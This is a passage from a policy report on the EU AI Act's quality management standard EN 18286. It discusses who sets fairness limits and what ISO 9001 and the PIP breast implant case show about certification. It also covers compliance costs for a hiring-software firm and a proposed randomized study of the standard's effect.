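The Commission relies for legitimacy mainly on its power to refuse citation and on the right of governments and the Parliament to object. These safeguards protect against a standard that contradicts the Act, but they work less well where the Act is vague. The Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that complies with the law. But if the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a strict standard and a lenient one could both comply, and the experts would choose between them.

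On the other hand, if the experts leave such questions out of the standard, the provider decides them alone until an authority or a court rules otherwise, which may take years. The hiring firm's managing director has even less of a mandate than JTC 21, and a direct financial interest in the answer. The questions don't go back to Parliament, because the Act is already law and legislators left these details out deliberately.

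EN 18286 mostly leaves companies to choose their own limits. The experts avoided the kind of decision that critics say they have no right to make, but the drawback is that companies make it instead. The drafts on risk and bias come closer to making such decisions, so the objection will matter more for them. A sensible division of labour would let the experts specify how to measure a difference between age groups, and let the Commission, through its guidelines, and ultimately the courts decide how large a difference is acceptable.

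### A new regulation on standards

In early October 2026, while the Ombudsman's inquiry was still open, the Commission proposed a new Regulation on European Standardisation. It would replace Regulation 1025/2012, the law that defines the role of CEN and CENELEC, the rights of the four subsidised organisations and the procedure for objections. The Commission wants standards to appear faster and wants smaller companies to have more influence on them.

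Writing for OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. BEUC had called for reform two years earlier, but with a different emphasis. It wanted the regulation to reflect the special status of harmonised standards as "part of EU law", and to let the Commission require the European standards bodies to draft certain standards themselves.

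Speed and participation can conflict. The quickest way to finish a standard is to have a few experienced people write it, and most of those people work for companies that can spare them from other work. Giving small companies more influence does not by itself help consumers, workers or job applicants.

Parliament and the Council can still change the text. They could add requirements that the Ombudsman could only suggest, such as a duty to publish the interests each expert represents. They could also require the Commission to put every cited standard online. The negotiations will probably take too long to affect most of the AI Act's first standards, whose drafters are working under the 2012 rules.

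## Does a quality management system make AI systems safer?

Nobody has yet measured whether EN 18286 makes AI systems safer, and ISO/IEC 42001 is also too new to offer much evidence. For now, the case for EN 18286 rests on an argument about how companies avoid mistakes and on the record of quality management in other industries.

### How quality management should prevent harm

The argument has five steps, and each assumes something about the company. For the hiring firm, they look like this:

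| Step | How it should reduce harm | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Staff run the age test on every new version, even in a busy week | Somebody foresaw this kind of harm |
| Assigned responsibility | The quality manager can refuse a release | The managing director accepts the refusal |
| Testing before release | The firm finds a fault before it affects any applicant | The test data resemble real applicants |
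| Monitoring after the sale | The firm notices faults that its tests missed | Employers share their results |
| Correction | The firm stops the harm and keeps the fault from returning | The firm can find the cause |

Monitoring and correction only limit harm. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects in March gains nothing from a repair in June.

Each step also depends on the one before. Suppose the firm's tests expose 70% of harmful faults, staff recognise 90% of those, and management then holds back the release in 80% of the recognised cases. The firm would stop only about half of all harmful faults (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504), even though each step usually works. EN 18286 can ensure that the firm has a test plan and clear responsibilities. It has less influence on whether the tests cover the right faults, which depends on how well the firm knows its product and the people it ranks.

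### What happened to companies with ISO 9001

The best place to look for evidence is ISO 9001, which companies have used for decades. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. It matched companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't, and compared their later outcomes.

The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters also grew faster in sales, employment, payroll and average pay. The results for safety were much weaker. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Perhaps minor accidents became rarer while expensive ones continued, though the small drop in injury rates could also be due to chance.

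The main problem with such studies is that companies choose whether to adopt the standard. Researchers can match companies by size or industry, but they can't easily see which ones have careful managers. A company may also seek a certificate because a large customer demands one, and then grow because of that customer's orders. If careful companies are more likely to adopt ISO 9001, even the slight fall in injuries may be partly due to their care rather than the standard.

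Record-keeping can bias the result in the other direction. A company that starts writing everything down may report accidents it used to ignore, so its recorded injury rate could rise while the workplace gets safer. The same will be true of serious incidents under the AI Act, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how safe a provider's products are.

ISO 9001 aims to satisfy customers, and any effect on injuries is a by-product. EN 18286 directly targets harm to people, so it could be better at preventing it. But the California study mainly shows that quality management goes together with commercial success, which doesn't mean that it protects outsiders such as job applicants.

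Medical devices are a closer comparison because EU law requires their makers to have a quality system that covers safety. Team-NB's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), a position paper by the European association of notified bodies for these products, reports better documentation, stronger clinical evidence and a "more mature quality and compliance culture" under the current rules. Notified bodies see the internal workings of many companies, but they also make their money from the audits. Better documentation and stronger evidence also don't prove that fewer patients are harmed.

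### The PIP breast implant fraud

The best-known failure also comes from medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants under a quality system that an outside auditor regularly approved. Around 2000, its managers decided to save money by filling some implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel they had declared. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* (Verbruggen and van Leeuwen) describes how PIP kept the industrial silicone out of its books and falsified invoices for the medical gel.

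The auditor was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that acted as PIP's notified body. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never physically inspected an implant. When the French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. Early studies suggested that these ruptured more often than other implants, and many women had them removed.

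TÜV Rheinland says in its statement on the litigation, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the final products. PIP gave the auditors a design dossier, batch records and manufacturing instructions, all of which described the approved gel. The company also notes that the French criminal courts treated it as a victim of the fraud.

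However, the auditors had seen documents that should have made them suspicious. According to *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a judgment by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, the purchase orders the auditors checked showed too little approved gel for the number of implants. PIP bought no approved gel in 2004. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that TÜV Rheinland never audited PIP's business records. Both accounts can be true if the auditors looked at the orders but never compared them with production.

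That comparison needs no knowledge of chemistry. If a factory makes 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each, it needs 30 tonnes, and an auditor who finds orders for 10 tonnes has a question to ask. (These figures are invented.)

The auditors also noted large and repeated departures from the approved quality system, for instance in sterilisation and complaint handling. The Cour de cassation found that the auditors had played down these departures and had recommended keeping the certificate, while TÜV Rheinland's French subcontractor grew closer to PIP over the years.

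### What the courts expected of the auditor

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. PIP was insolvent. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when they can claim compensation.

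National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing she had submitted showed that TÜV Rheinland knew or should have known about the fraud before her operation. In France, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced that the court had held the company liable to 13,456 women. Each received a provisional €3,000, about €40 million in total. The French judges reasoned that a check of the gel quantities would have led to surprise visits, which would have exposed the fraud.

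In February 2023 the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 in compensation, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled on a parallel case from Paris. The Paris court had held that TÜV Rheinland needed to make surprise visits only from September 2006. The Cour de cassation partly overturned that ruling, calling it contradictory because the missing gel was visible in the records before then. TÜV Rheinland stresses that the litigation then continued before a court in Lyon.

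### Could the same thing happen with AI?

PIP is an extreme case. As Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out, certification is not meant to detect fraud, and its success depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules. The scandal also doesn't show how many faults quality systems prevented at honest manufacturers. Most harmful AI systems will probably come from careless or rushed companies, and quality management is better suited to preventing those problems than to stopping fraud.

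But the temptation to save money is the same, and fraud is easier with software. A data scientist who changes one number in a test report leaves much less evidence than a factory that has to buy, store and hide barrels of industrial silicone.

An official could still adapt the gel check by comparing the hiring firm's test results with its delivery records. Suppose the firm's files contain four age tests for 2028, but its servers delivered nine versions to customers that year. At least five of those versions would have had no test of their own. The standard makes this comparison possible by requiring both sets of records, but it can't make an outsider compare them.

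After the PIP scandal, the EU made the missing checks compulsory for medical devices. Under the 2017 regulation, notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, test samples, and verify that the amount of raw material matches the number of products. The AI Act doesn't require unannounced visits. The hiring firm assesses itself, so only the market surveillance authority can make such checks.

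The rules for medical devices may loosen again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that, according to Team-NB, would reduce audits of quality systems, unannounced audits and the sampling of technical documentation. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry association, argues that notified bodies could then adjust their audits to the risk, the manufacturer's history and problems reported after sale. This is reasonable in principle, because a company with a long clean record needs less attention than one with many complaints.

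BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objects in *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026) to allowing unannounced audits only "for cause", meaning when the auditor has a specific reason. The PIP case supports this objection. The auditors had a reason in 2004, when the purchase orders showed no approved gel, but a reason helps only if somebody notices it, and routine surprise visits don't depend on that.

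### A good procedure with a low target

An honest company can also follow EN 18286 and still sell a poor product, because it chooses its own limits. Suppose the hiring firm and a competitor both shortlist 60% of qualified younger applicants. The hiring firm keeps its limit for applicants aged 50 or over at 90% of that rate, while the competitor has chosen 70%. Both can have flawless records, even though the hiring firm must shortlist at least 540 of every 1,000 qualified older applicants and the competitor only 420.

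Defenders of the standard reply that product requirements belong elsewhere. They are legally right, because Articles 9 to 15 and discrimination law apply to the competitor regardless of its quality management system.

This only partly answers the objection. The missing product standards should make a 70% limit harder to defend, but they probably won't set a number. If their methods allow both 70% and 90%, the older applicants are no better off until an authority or a court decides.

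The other, stronger reply is that authorities need records to investigate. If a rejected applicant complains about the competitor, an official can find the 70% limit in the file, see who approved it, check the results for each version and then dispute the limit itself. A provider without a quality management system might have overwritten the old model and kept no test results, so the authority would first have to reconstruct what happened, perhaps months after the vacancy closed.

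However, officials may never open the records unless someone complains, and applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. The records will protect applicants much better if authorities also inspect some providers at random.

Quality management could even do some harm if it reassures people too much. The Cour de cassation observed that the CE marking inspires trust because it is supposed to show that a product has passed strict checks. Hiring software will carry the same marking after only its provider has assessed it. An employer who thinks an outsider has tested the software for age bias may check the shortlists less carefully.

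On the evidence so far, EN 18286 will probably reduce careless mistakes at companies that want to avoid them. It will do much less about companies with low standards, and little about those that lie, unless authorities use the records it creates.

### What it costs

A small company may have to pay a lot for the modest benefits of a quality management system. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS, estimated that a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. The estimate predates both the final Act and EN 18286, so it is only a rough guide to what companies will pay. A company that already has ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 should pay less.

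The upper figure for setting up the system is 5.5% of the hiring firm's annual turnover of €6 million. Even the lower figure is more than the firm's maximum fine of €180,000. But the authority can also take the firm's only product off the market, so the fine alone doesn't show whether breaking the law would be cheaper than complying.

If the firm spreads the €330,000 over five years and adds the annual maintenance, it pays about €137,000 a year, or 27 cents for each of its 500,000 applications. If the quality management system prevents one fault like the one with the large-print CVs, which affected 1,000 applicants a year, the firm pays about €137 for each applicant it spares. That seems a fair price for a chance at a job. A start-up with the same costs but only 5,000 applications would pay about €27 for each, which could make its product impossible to sell.

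Experience with medical devices suggests that costs aren't necessarily lower for small companies. Team-NB says assessing a device from a small manufacturer often takes as much work as assessing one from a large manufacturer, and sometimes more, because small companies tend to have less mature quality systems and more faults to correct. The association was arguing against compulsory discounts for such companies, so it had an interest in saying this. But the explanation is plausible, and it applies to a provider's internal work too.

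Fees for outside audits are small for the medical device industry as a whole. In 2024, notified bodies earned €219 million from quality system certificates, roughly 0.13% of an EU market worth about €170 billion. That figure leaves out what manufacturers spend on their own quality staff. The hiring firm pays no outside audit fees, so nearly all its costs are for staff and advisers.

### How to find out whether it works

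A study of EN 18286 would have to avoid both weaknesses of the ISO 9001 research. It should keep careful companies from selecting themselves into the group that adopts the standard, and it should measure harm without relying on the companies' own reports.

Researchers could recruit 200 small providers of hiring software that have no quality management system and randomly choose half to get free help with adopting EN 18286. Before the help starts and again a year later, the researchers would send pairs of invented CVs, identical except for the applicant's age, through every product and measure how often each product shortlists the older applicant.

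Suppose 60% of the companies offered help adopt the standard and 20% of the others do. If the older applicants' relative rate improves by two percentage points more in the group offered help, the estimated effect on companies that adopted the standard because of the help is five points (2 ÷ 0.4, the difference in adoption rates). This holds only if the help has no other effect, so the advisers would have to explain the standard without repairing the software.

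A cheaper study would compare products launched just before 2 December 2027, which can escape the high-risk rules, with products launched just after. But providers with weak procedures have the most reason to launch early, so this comparison would also suffer from self-selection.

The lottery would have to take place soon, before the high-risk rules start. After that, researchers could still compare EN 18286 with other quality management systems, but they would no longer have a lawful comparison group with no such system.
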